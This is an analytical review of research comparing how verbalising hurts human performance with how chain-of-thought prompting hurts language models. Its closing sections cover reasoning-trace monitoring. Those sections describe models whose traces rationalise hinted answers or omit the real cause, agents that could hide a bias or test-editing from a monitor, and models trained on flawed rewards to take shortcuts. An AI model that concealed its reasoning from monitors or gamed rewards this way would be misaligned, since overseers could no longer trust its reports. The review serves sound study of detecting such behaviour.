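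In the last two experiments, people thought aloud while they worked and were told to say whatever crossed their minds without planning it. The researchers compared insight problems with ordinary logical problems of similar difficulty. In the fourth experiment, thinking aloud lowered the success rate by 35 points on the insight problems and by less than 2 points on the logical ones. This is evidence against explanations such as stress or divided attention, which should have affected both kinds of problem.

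Some participants also got a hint that they might be stuck in a wrong approach and should try another, but the hint didn't help. With it, thinking aloud lowered success by 22 points on insight problems and by 29 points on ordinary ones. Schooler and colleagues suggest that the hint made people search their memory for a trick in the ordinary problems too, and that talking disrupts such a search. They had not predicted this result, so it needs a separate test.

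The 35-point figure probably overstates the effect. These two experiments used only three insight problems, which the researchers had chosen because they showed the strongest effects in the first two experiments. Some later experiments with other insight problems found no effect. In one, people who thought aloud were behind halfway through the allotted time but had solved as many problems as the others by the end.

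### Choosing between options with many features

In *Think Different* (2004), Ap Dijksterhuis reported that people may choose better when they don't deliberate. Participants read about several apartments, each with a dozen good and bad features that appeared one at a time. Some judged the apartments immediately, some thought about them for a few minutes, and others spent the same time on a distracting task. The distracted group was best at telling the good apartments from the bad ones. Dijksterhuis attributed this to unconscious thought, which could supposedly weigh more information than conscious thought.

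This result has held up much less well than the one on faces. In *On Making the Right Choice*, Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) ran a replication with 399 participants under the conditions thought most likely to produce the effect, and found no advantage for the distracted group. Their meta-analysis of earlier experiments found positive results only in studies with small samples. This pattern is expected if there is no effect and researchers mostly publish the small studies that happen to find one.

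Even if the effect were real, it might have been due to memory. People who deliberated had to recall dozens of features they could no longer see. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* gives this as a reason not to expect the same problem in language models.

In a related experiment, as Schooler and colleagues describe it, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had people taste and rate strawberry jams, and asked some of them to write down the reasons for their preferences before rating. This group's ratings agreed much less with those of professional tasters than the ratings of people who just tasted. The group's ratings did closely match their written reasons, which suggests that they based their judgements on whatever they could put into words. However, disagreeing with an expert about jam is not clearly a mistake.

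### When deliberating and thinking aloud do no harm

Deliberation helps people with many problems. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* cites research by Travers and colleagues (2016) showing that people who spend longer on such questions are more likely to get them right. This is a correlation, and people who take longer may also be better at mathematics or more motivated. But deliberation could help here, because people can reject the first answer by checking it. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

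Thinking aloud is also a standard research method, so psychologists have often tested whether it changes the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon reviewed this evidence in the 1980s. They concluded that saying what they are already thinking may slow people down but hardly changes their accuracy. Performance changes mainly when people must also do something extra, such as give reasons for each step. A meta-analysis of 94 comparisons by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) supports them. It found a correlation of −0.03 between thinking aloud and performance, which was indistinguishable from zero, while asking people to explain their thoughts tended to improve performance.

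This fits most of the experiments in which verbalizing hurt performance, since the participants had to describe a face, state rules or give reasons. Schooler and colleagues' experiments on insight are the main exception, because their instructions followed the standard think-aloud procedure. They argue that Ericsson and Simon's conclusion assumes that people fall silent when they have nothing to report. In their experiments, a researcher prompted anyone who was silent for more than 15 seconds, and some participants may have kept talking about an approach that wasn't working. An average effect close to zero across many kinds of task also doesn't rule out harm on a few of them.

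Lane and Schooler (2004), in *Skimming the Surface*, found another exception. Their participants read 16 short stories and later saw 8 new ones. Each new story shared its underlying structure with one earlier story and only surface details with another. In both experiments, people who thought aloud were more likely to be reminded of the story with similar details and less likely to be reminded of the one with the same structure. All the material was verbal, so the problem can't have been that the stories were hard to describe. Lane and Schooler explain the result by arguing that the relations between events are harder to put into words than the details.

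### Why words might get in the way

The simplest explanation of verbal overshadowing is that a poor description interferes with a good memory. Someone who remembers a face well but can only describe it as "thin, with dark hair" may later look for a thin man with dark hair. If so, verbalising should do the most harm to people who perceive more than they can express. Chin and Schooler describe a study that offers some evidence for this. People tasted a wine, described it and then tried to recognise it. Describing the wine impaired recognition only in regular wine drinkers without training. Trained experts had the vocabulary for what they tasted, and people who didn't drink wine had little detailed memory of the taste for a description to interfere with.

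The wine drinkers may have differed in other ways, so the same researchers trained people to recognise mushrooms. They assigned some participants to perceptual training and others to training in concepts they could put into words. Describing a mushroom then impaired recognition after perceptual training and tended to improve it after conceptual training. Whether putting thoughts into words helps can therefore depend on how someone learned the task.

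But several findings don't fit this explanation. In many studies, people who gave better descriptions were no better at recognising the face. In an experiment by Dodson and colleagues, participants saw a man's face and a woman's face, and describing either one impaired memory for both. Describing a car has also impaired memory for a face, even though a description of a car can't contain false information about the face.

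Schooler (2002) argues in *Verbalization Produces a Transfer Inappropriate Processing Shift* that verbalising changes how people process what comes next. On this account, people normally recognise a face as a whole, but describing anything, even a car, makes them examine separate features, and they keep doing this during the test. *When do words hurt?* adds that the demands of the final memory test can change or even reverse the effect, which is consistent with the idea that performance depends on whether the way of thinking suits the test.

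A third possibility is that people become more cautious, and the line-ups without the robber showed that this accounts for part of the effect on identification rates. These explanations can all be partly right. *No verbal overshadowing in aphantasia* (Monzel, Handlogten and Reuter, 2024) found the effect in 70 ordinary participants but not in 61 people who cannot form mental images. Perhaps these people had no image for the words to interfere with, or they already relied on separate features and so had no better process to abandon.

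### Where mismatch and distribution shift meet

Most of these experiments involve little or no distribution shift. The robber in the line-up is the same man people saw in the film, and the valid strings in the grammar test come from the same grammar as the strings people memorised. Such experiments can show that putting thoughts into words hurts performance on some tasks, but not that it makes people worse at unfamiliar problems.

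Insight problems and analogies are closer to generalization outside the training distribution. An insight problem looks familiar, but the usual approach fails, much as a shortcut learned in training can fail on new data. Finding an analogy means ignoring surface details and recognising a known structure in new material. In both cases, verbalising seems to have kept people focused on what was obvious or easy to say, the opposite of what one would hope reasoning does under distribution shift. But the evidence on insight is mixed, and neither set of experiments compared familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same problem.

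When categories have exceptions, a shift in the test items could turn the harm from putting thoughts into words into a benefit. The learner who followed the simple rule sorted eight of the ten vehicles correctly, and the learner who memorised them sorted all ten. If both then sort new vehicles that all follow the rule, the first learner gets them all right and the second can only guess. If the new vehicles are mostly exceptions, the first learner does worse than guessing.

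## Testing models on the tasks where thinking hurts people

If putting thoughts into words makes people worse at some tasks, writing out a chain of thought might do the same to language models. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* adapted six of the human experiments into tests for models and compared results with and without written reasoning. Reasoning clearly hurt performance on the tests involving artificial grammars, faces and categories with exceptions. Results on the other three tests were mixed.

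### Artificial grammars

The grammar test closely follows the one that Fallshore and Schooler gave to students. The researchers generated 100 random grammars and showed each model 15 valid strings from one of them. The task was then to determine whether a new string followed the same rules. Half of the 4,400 new strings were valid, and each of the others had one wrong letter. The researchers used two prompts, one requesting only "Yes" or "No" and the other requesting reasoning before the answer.

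| Model | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.7% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 51.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the weaker models' scores had little room to fall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only exception, and even with reasoning it scored lower than Claude 3 Opus did without it.

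OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons, scored 57.7% on 440 of the problems, while GPT-4o scored 94.0% on them when it answered directly. The difference in training between the two models probably explains only a small part of this 36-point gap, because GPT-4o's score fell by about 31 points, to 62.5%, when it wrote out its reasoning on 440 problems, apparently the same ones. When GPT-4o wrote five lines of thought and voted for the best one, it scored only 64.6%.

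In one published trace, GPT-4o had to decide whether DGBDQC belonged with strings such as FDMQUQC, DGUMQR and DGBDC. It wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the new string because it has six. Only six of the 15 examples have seven letters. The new string is valid, and every pair of neighbouring letters in it also occurs in the examples, so a crude check of letter pairs would have accepted it. Stating a false rule and then following it could also explain the students' results.

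Telling GPT-4o to look at letter pairs raised accuracy to only 68.4%. Simplifying the grammars didn't remove the harm from reasoning until they became trivial. The original grammars, pictured as street maps, had six junctions. With five junctions, reasoning lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.6%, and with four, from 83.7% to 66.5%. With three, accuracy was 100% with or without reasoning.

Because the grammars are random, the models can't have memorised them in training. But the test strings follow the same grammar as the examples in the prompt, so the test measures how well a model learns a new pattern, not what happens when the pattern changes.

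### Faces

In the face test, a model saw a picture of a person and had to find the same person among five other pictures. The researchers used an image generator to make 500 such problems. All the faces in each problem fitted the same description of age, gender, race, eye colour and hair.

All six models did worse with reasoning. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Gemini 1.5 Pro from 66.0% to 54.6%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. The results for the other two, both versions of InternVL2, are weak evidence. Even without reasoning, both scored below the 20% expected from guessing, and the drop for one of them was not statistically significant.

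The proposed explanation is that words capture too little of a face. If so, the harm should shrink when a description is enough to pick out the right person. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* tested this with GPT-4o on 100 problems in which the five candidates had different descriptions. With step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 61% to 32%, a larger drop than in the main test. This counts against the explanation, although the paper presents it as evidence that the main result generalizes.

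The human parallel is also loose here because the models didn't have to remember the first picture, which stayed in the prompt while they answered. Interference with a fading memory therefore can't be what hurt them. Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that the size of the effect in people depends on when they describe the face, and that it is small when they do so straight away. Words may still be a poor medium for comparing pictures. Xie and Alanwar cite work in which models that reason in images or internal vectors outperform models that use written chains of thought on several tasks.

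### Labels with exceptions

The third test used lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to class A or class B. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles" predicted the class for eight of the ten. Three other features were irrelevant, and each vehicle had its own licence plate. The model guessed the class of one vehicle at a time, and after each guess the right answer was added to the prompt and kept there. The model went through the list up to 15 times, stopping early if it got all ten right in one pass.

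GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With reasoning, GPT-4o stalled at about eight correct vehicles out of ten, which is as many as the simple rule gets right. From the second pass on, it could have gotten every vehicle right by looking up the licence plate in the prompt.

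On the first pass, however, GPT-4o did better with reasoning. It had not seen any of the vehicles before, so the rule was the best guide available. Reasoning helped GPT-4o generalize to new vehicles but hurt its performance on familiar ones.

The researchers also replaced the plate with a number that was always 0 for class A and 1 for class B. This rule is easy to state and has no exceptions. GPT-4o learned the list in an average of 1.8 passes when it answered directly. With reasoning, it failed to learn the list within seven passes in 29 of 30 trials. It can't have failed because the rule was hard to express.

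Better instructions did remove the harm. When the prompt told GPT-4o to focus on the licence plate, it learned the list in 11 of 30 trials with reasoning. When the prompt told it to check whether an earlier vehicle had the same plate, it succeeded in 14 of 15. With both instructions, it succeeded on the second pass in every trial, with or without reasoning. But these prompts give away the solution, so the results show only that the model could use the right method when given it.

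### Three tests with mixed results

The logic test consisted of two sentences. The first had the form "if A, then it is always the case that B". The second was either "A, but not B", which contradicts the first, or just "not B", which doesn't. People became worse at spotting the contradiction after trying to explain how both sentences could be true.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy instead rose from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set of sentences and from 51.4% to 94.3% on another. Llama 3.1 70B also gained a lot. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro had done better than GPT-4o without reasoning but mostly lost 3 to 8 points with it. The researchers' explanation is that the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models' training data contain many logic problems. This fits the average result but doesn't explain why two models lost accuracy.

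In the second test, a model saw a drawing of two cups of different shapes, one with water in it. The model had to choose how much water the other cup needed so that both would start to spill at the same angle. People do this better by imagining the movement than by thinking in words. Reasoning did not significantly change the accuracy of any of the five models. GPT-4o went from 38% to 40%, for example, and both Claude models went from 42% to 38%. The researchers suggest that models have no experience of movement to draw on, so reasoning has nothing to disrupt. But the test had only 100 problems, so it could easily miss an effect of several points.

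The last test was the choice between apartments, now with 80 features each. GPT-4o rated how much each feature would matter to an average tenant, and the correct choice was the apartment with the highest average rating. Reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy by 10 to 14 points, depending on how close the best two apartments were, and Claude 3 Opus's by 1 to 15. GPT-4o's accuracy changed little, except for a 7-point gain on the easiest choices. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from over 40% to between 5% and 20% because it often failed to give an answer.

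*Mind Your Step (by Step)* attributes the difference between models and people to memory, but a large replication found no advantage for people who didn't deliberate, so there may be no such difference. The scoring also favours reasoning, because the researchers defined the right answer by adding up the importance of each feature, which can be done step by step.

### Is this a good way to find harmful cases?

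The researchers tested whether choosing tasks based on psychology reveals more harm from reasoning than choosing them at random. They collected all 50 differences between direct answering and reasoning from their six tasks, then drew 100,000 random samples of 50 from 378 such differences reported by Sprague and colleagues. No sample had a larger average loss than theirs, and only 11 had at least as many losses.

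The tasks clearly differ from Sprague's, but that is easy to achieve, because reasoning produces large gains on many of Sprague's tasks. The paper gives exact accuracies for 47 of the 50 differences, all except those from the vehicle test, and these 47 average a loss of 0.3 points. Without the three apartment results for Llama, they average a gain of 1.9 points. The 50 results also aren't independent, since 15 come from the logic test and 12 from the apartments. So the method finds tasks where reasoning helps less than usual. Predicting whether reasoning will do harm on a particular task requires further arguments about how models differ from people, and it is unclear to what extent the researchers made those arguments before they saw the results.

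### Hidden rules in games

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found a similar problem without starting from human experiments. They showed models records of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack and asked them to work out the rules. Some rules were normal, such as a piece that moves any number of squares diagonally. Others were special rules the researchers had made up. For example, one chess piece moved any distance in a straight line and then exactly two squares vertically, and a poker hand with alternating red and black cards counted as a straight.

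Most models identified over 90% of the normal rules. On the special rules, the reasoning models consistently did worse than the others. For the chess piece with the two-square shift, non-reasoning models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%.

However, no model was tested in both conditions. The non-reasoning group was GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5-Max and Grok-2, and the reasoning group was o3, QwQ-32B, Grok-3-Mini and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Several of the reasoning models are much smaller than the non-reasoning ones, which could explain much of the gap.

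The scoring is another weakness, because GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested, also judged whether each proposed rule matched the true one. The scoring used three GPT-4o votes per rule, which reduces random errors but not any bias toward GPT-4o's own wording.

Two people also examined each failed trace from three of the reasoning models. Between 79% and 95% of the failures, depending on the game and model, came from mistakes in working out a step. The most common mistake, doing arithmetic on things like card suits or chess pieces, accounted for 40–61% of failures. In other traces, the models generalized from too few examples or invented rules unsupported by the record.

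Instructions helped here too. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a solution template, worked examples that avoided unnecessary arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With all three, accuracy on several special rules in chess and dice rose by 20–40%, and the reasoning models overtook the non-reasoning models in most games. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the non-reasoning models got no template or examples.

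### Does the theory imply a best length?

Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a simple model of how a belief changes during reasoning. Let e_k be the distance between the model's belief and the right answer after step k. Each step produces some evidence, and the model shifts its belief by a fraction γ of it. The evidence points towards the right answer to a degree α, between −1 and 1, and also contains random noise ε. The error then follows

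e_k = (1 − γα) · e_(k−1) − γε

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the error is 3. If we ignore the noise, a well-chosen step with α = 1 reduces the error to 1.5. An irrelevant step with α = 0 leaves it at 3, and a misleading one with α = −1 increases it to 4.5.

They derive a best number of steps from this. Each useful step shrinks the original error but also adds noise. They argue that after a certain point the new noise outweighs the benefit, so the total error falls at first and then rises.

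This doesn't follow if all the steps are alike, because a useful step shrinks the noise from earlier steps as well as the original error. With constant α and γ, both above 0, the expected squared error after N steps is

E(N) = C + (E(0) − C) · (1 − γα)^(2N)

where C depends on the amount of noise. If the error starts above C, it falls with every step and levels off at C. If it starts below C, it rises from the first step. It never falls and then rises. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and a noise variance of 3, C is 1, and a squared error of 9 goes to 3, then 1.5, then about 1.1.

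A best length does exist if later steps are worse than earlier ones. In the same example, if every step after the fourth is irrelevant (α = 0), each one adds 0.75 to the squared error. Real chains may well deteriorate like this, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do. The failed traces also give little sign that length was the main problem, since stopping too early or too late accounted for less than 8% of failures in every game.

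### The same models with and without reasoning

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of comparing different models by testing each of 16 models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each problem, the model saw a few inputs with their outputs and had to produce the output for a new input. The nine datasets included grid puzzles, lists of numbers and translations into artificial languages. The researchers consider most of these datasets relatively far from the models' training data.

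Direct answering was 5.1 points more accurate on average, and its advantage grew with the number of examples on the two datasets where the researchers varied that number. This is good evidence that prompting for written reasoning can hurt when a model has to learn a rule from examples. The larger models lost less accuracy, and sometimes none.

Part of the harm comes from the distance reasoning puts between the examples and the answer. When models recited Shakespeare's sonnets or counted down from a number before answering, accuracy generally fell as the filler got longer. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers placed the reasoning before the examples, but it was still lower than with direct answering. On two datasets, real reasoning did more harm than the filler, so the content of the reasoning must also matter.

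Models were worse at finding a rule than at applying one they had been given. On MiniSCAN, a small translation task, they could both find and apply the rule on only 5.3% of problems, but answered 16.7% correctly when they reasoned. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can also use the examples without stating the rule, and that a wrong rule in its written reasoning interferes with doing so. Models trained to reason used about 40 times as many tokens but did no better than ordinary models answering directly.

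### Turning thinking on and off in newer models

All these models are old now, and the newest in the grammar and game studies is from April 2025. Turning thinking on and off in hybrid models is a fairer test.

Four papers have made such comparisons. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses simple questions from 72 domains, and *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) uses 100 brainteasers that are easy for people. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that depend on single characters, such as recognising palindromes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses theory-of-mind tests, including the Hi-ToM and ToMATO datasets.

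| Model | Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Simple questions | 95.9% | 98.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simple questions | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Brainteasers | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Brainteasers | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Palindromes, no examples | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Palindromes, one example | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Palindromes, four examples | 95.2% | 88.6% |
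| Qwen3-8B | Hi-ToM | 55.8% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Hi-ToM | 58.6% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | ToMATO | 70.5% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | ToMATO | 73.2% | 71.4% |

On simple questions, the main drawback of thinking is the time and money it takes. Qwen3-8B used about 1,600 thinking tokens per question to gain 2 points. But the test can hardly reveal any harm from thinking, because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only general questions that another model had answered correctly in all eight attempts.

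On palindromes, thinking helped Qwen3.6-27B when the prompt had no examples and hurt it when there were one or four. With four examples, the model recognised 77% of real palindromes with thinking and 91% without, and it rejected nearly all other strings either way. The examples showed only answers, which may have hurt accuracy by encouraging the model to stop checking early. Thinking made almost no difference to Gemma 4 31B on palindromes or on three other tasks where it was already close to perfect.

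The theory-of-mind results need even more caution. Gong and colleagues limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is about that length, so some may have been cut off before the model finished. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, it scored 70.6%, far more than in either normal mode. Hi-ToM also has the strong shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found, so a model could lose points by reasoning about people's beliefs instead of using the shortcut.

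On Hi-ToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 also fell with more thinking, from 83.8% at the lowest effort setting to 69.3% at the highest. If the token limit applied to o3, it could explain part of this drop too.

The question format mattered as much as the thinking. Hi-ToM questions come with up to 15 options, and some traces contained arguments for picking one of them instead of following the story. Removing the options raised Qwen3-8B's score from 48.1% to 62.9% with thinking on and lowered it from 55.7% to 51.0% with thinking off. Thinking therefore lowered the score by about 8 points with the options and raised it by about 12 without them.

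### What the human experiments predict now

The brainteasers most resemble the insight problems on which thinking aloud sometimes hurts people. One group of questions relies on unstated assumptions, such as that a surgeon is a man. Another relies on physical facts that are easy to overlook, such as that returning a rental car requires driving it to the agency, even if the agency is across the street.

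Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the questions about assumptions by 20 points, although the human results suggest that it should hurt on such questions. On questions about what people mean in a social situation, Opus gained 33 points and GPT-5.4 gained 27. But reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy on everyday physics by 27 points and Opus's accuracy on questions about the scope of words by 20.

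These differences are very uncertain. Each group has only five questions, and a language model graded the answers. Tang describes ten runs per question but also gives a total of 300 responses per model. The percentages fit only three runs per question, so the 27-point drop in physics amounts to four responses out of 15.

The effect of thinking on perception is harder to judge. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) found a mixed effect, whereas *Mind Your Step* would suggest that thinking makes models worse at seeing. When thinking was available, Claude models followed the illusion more consistently, but a warning in the prompt also had more effect on them. Claude Sonnet thought in only 31% of the cases where it could, so the cases with and without thinking may differ in other ways.

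Learned associations don't fully match the human pattern either. Apsel and Jones found that reasoning weakened many stereotypes but not associations between neutral words.

Some of the clearest recent losses from step-by-step reasoning are on palindromes. The human experiments give no reason to expect these losses, because checking a palindrome means comparing letters one pair at a time, which is easy to put into words.

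The human experiments therefore help in choosing which tasks to test, but they are a weak guide to the results. It seems more informative to ask whether a model's reasoning is likely to settle on a wrong rule when the prompt contains better evidence. GPT-4o settled on wrong rules about string length and about the vehicles, and the reasoning models did so when they applied arithmetic to card suits. Only the vehicle test closely matches a known human failure, in which people who explain a category keep to a rule despite its exceptions. Even in that test, three sentences of instructions removed the harm.

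## What a reasoning trace can tell a monitor

Companies that use language models as agents often have a second model, called a monitor, watch the first. Some monitors see only the agent's actions, such as the commands it runs. Others also read its reasoning trace, which may reveal a plan to cheat before the agent carries it out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends investing in monitoring reasoning traces but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

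A trace can contain the computation that the answer depends on, or it can accompany an answer that the model reached some other way. When GPT-4 received random steps, its accuracy fell sharply on multiplication but barely changed on addition, so it needed the written steps only for multiplication. In their own traces, DataAlchemy models sometimes wrote wrong steps before correct answers, and models trained on logic proofs often reached correct verdicts with invalid proofs.

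### Where a trace should be most informative

A monitor should therefore learn most from a trace when the model can't solve the problem without writing out its steps, and least when the model can solve it with a shortcut or a process it doesn't write down. This is an inference from experiments on accuracy, which did not measure what a monitor could detect.

If the inference is right, distribution shift can make traces more informative when it brings longer problems or new combinations of steps, because the model has to write its working down. Traces can become less informative if the shift adds a cue that gives away the answer, since the model then doesn't need to write its working down, even on a hard problem.

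A model may need to write out some of its reasoning to complete a task and still leave out something important. Suppose an agent compares thirty loans and recommends one from a lender it has been told to favour. It may have to write out the interest calculations, but it can favour the lender without writing out any steps, so the trace may not reveal the bias a monitor would want to know about.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that models are generally easier to monitor when they think for longer. This is the closest evidence for the inference that monitoring works better when a task requires written steps, but the result could also arise because longer traces give a monitor more text to search. A direct test would use one model and one kind of misbehaviour and vary only whether the task can be done without written steps.

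### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides faithfulness into four conditions. One of its examples is a right triangle with sides of 5, 12 and 13 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm.

- Causal relevance: changing a step should change the answer. If the model still answers 30 after someone changes 13 to 16, that step was irrelevant.
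- Causal dependence: the answer should come from the steps. If the prompt falsely states that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32 and the model copies this, its calculation of the third side had nothing to do with the answer.
- Completeness: the trace should include every important cause of the answer, such as that false statement.
- Soundness: the steps should follow correct standards of reasoning.

The last condition may not be necessary. Barez and colleagues call it "not a strict requirement", because a model's own reasoning can be bad, but then describe all four conditions as jointly necessary. GPT-4o rejected a valid letter string after wrongly stating in its trace that all the examples had seven letters. The trace was unsound, but it was probably an accurate account of why the model gave that answer.

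Each common test of faithfulness covers only some of these conditions. Researchers can test relevance by editing the steps and seeing whether the answer changes. They can test completeness by adding a hint to the prompt and seeing whether the trace mentions it. They can also compare the trace with the model's internal activations, if they have access to them.

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. That definition covers all available evidence, including actions and outputs, but here the term refers only to what a monitor can learn from the trace.

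Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three kinds of test in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In an intervention test, the researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect the effect in the model's reasoning. In a process test, the problem has known solution methods, and the monitor has to tell whether the model used a valid one. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

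Their score, g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of positive cases flagged) × (share of negative cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the cheating programs and clears 90% of the honest ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the honest programs. Intervention tests are more difficult because a model's answer can change by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) released most of the researchers' test data and added a filter to make the results less sensitive to cases dominated by this noise.

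An unfaithful trace can still be useful to a monitor. If a model writes that it will edit the tests instead of fixing the program, the monitor can flag this even if the model's stated reason is false. A faithful trace can also be of little use if it is too long or obscure for the monitor to understand.

### Traces that leave out the real route

Barez and colleagues collected cases in which a trace didn't match how the model reached its answer. They sorted these cases into three groups, which differ in how much a reader can still learn from the trace.

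| Mismatch | Example | What the trace is still worth |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalising a biased answer | The model adopts an answer suggested in the prompt and writes a derivation that leads to it | Little, because it describes the wrong cause |
| Silent correction | The model calculates a side as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment | Something, because a careful reader can see the inconsistency |
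| Hidden shortcut | The model solves a hard problem despite a nonsensical step in the derivation | Something, but only after further checks |

The strongest evidence is for rationalisation. Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often picked that position when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When Yanda Chen and colleagues put an answer in the prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

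Those experiments infer the real cause from how the answers change, whereas Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal activity. They gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 to produce 4.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of numbers that size. When asked how it did the sum, the model described carrying digits, the method taught in school. Barez and colleagues count this as a hidden shortcut, but the model gave that description after it had answered. The mismatch shows that models can be wrong about their own methods, and is weaker evidence about steps written before an answer.

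Barez and colleagues cite a warning by Zaman and Srivastava that tests with hints can overstate how unfaithful traces are. The prompt already contains the answer, so the model doesn't need to work anything out, and from the inference above we would expect an uninformative trace. The models tested are also old, dating from 2023 to 2025. These experiments show that a convincing trace can omit what decided the answer, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

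Many researchers have relied on traces anyway. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 18.6% of them, the main method depended on the assumption that traces describe the model's computation. In another 3.1%, a claim about safety or deployment rested on that assumption. The combined share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37). GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts, so these are rough estimates.

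### Confidence that rises too early

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes the steps, the answer can't depend much on them. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to detect shortcuts without judging the text of the trace. Its method, ConfLens, measures the model's confidence in its final answer after each step.

ConfLens gets the model to begin its final answer at each of these points and looks at the probabilities of the next token. It then calculates their entropy:

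H = −Σ p · log p

If ten tokens are equally likely, H is about 2.3. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, H is about 0.06. Low entropy counts as high confidence. ConfLens then takes the area under the confidence curve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the area is 0.5 if confidence rises steadily from 0 to 1, and 0.9 if it stays at 0.9 throughout.

The researchers created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they stated in the prompt that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number. In the second, they trained the model by reinforcement learning on problems with a hidden hint, such as a question number that was also the answer. In the third, they trained it with a flawed reward. The math checker accepted any number divisible by 5, and the code checker gave a high reward to any solution containing a "2".

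With hints, a solution counted as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. With the flawed reward, a solution counted as a shortcut if the flawed checker accepted the answer and a correct checker rejected it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The F1 score combines the share of shortcuts that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o read the traces. TRACE, an earlier method, also measures confidence partway through, but by sampling many answers.

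| Subject | Source of the shortcut | GPT-4o reading the trace | TRACE | ConfLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Professor's answer | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics | Hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics | Flawed reward | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Code | Professor's answer | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Code | Hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Code | Flawed reward | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

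If half of the solutions were shortcuts, flagging every solution would score 0.67, so the text may have given GPT-4o almost no useful information. ConfLens was much better when the model had learned the shortcut in training. No method did well when the shortcut was a professor's opinion in a code problem. On mathematics, ConfLens was about as accurate as TRACE for the two learned shortcuts and took 0.35 seconds per solution instead of 3.8.

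The model's stated confidence was a poor signal for detecting shortcuts. One version asked the model whether its answer would pass the check. In mathematics, this version had an AUROC between 0.28 and 0.47. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen shortcut gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest solution, so guessing would give 0.5.

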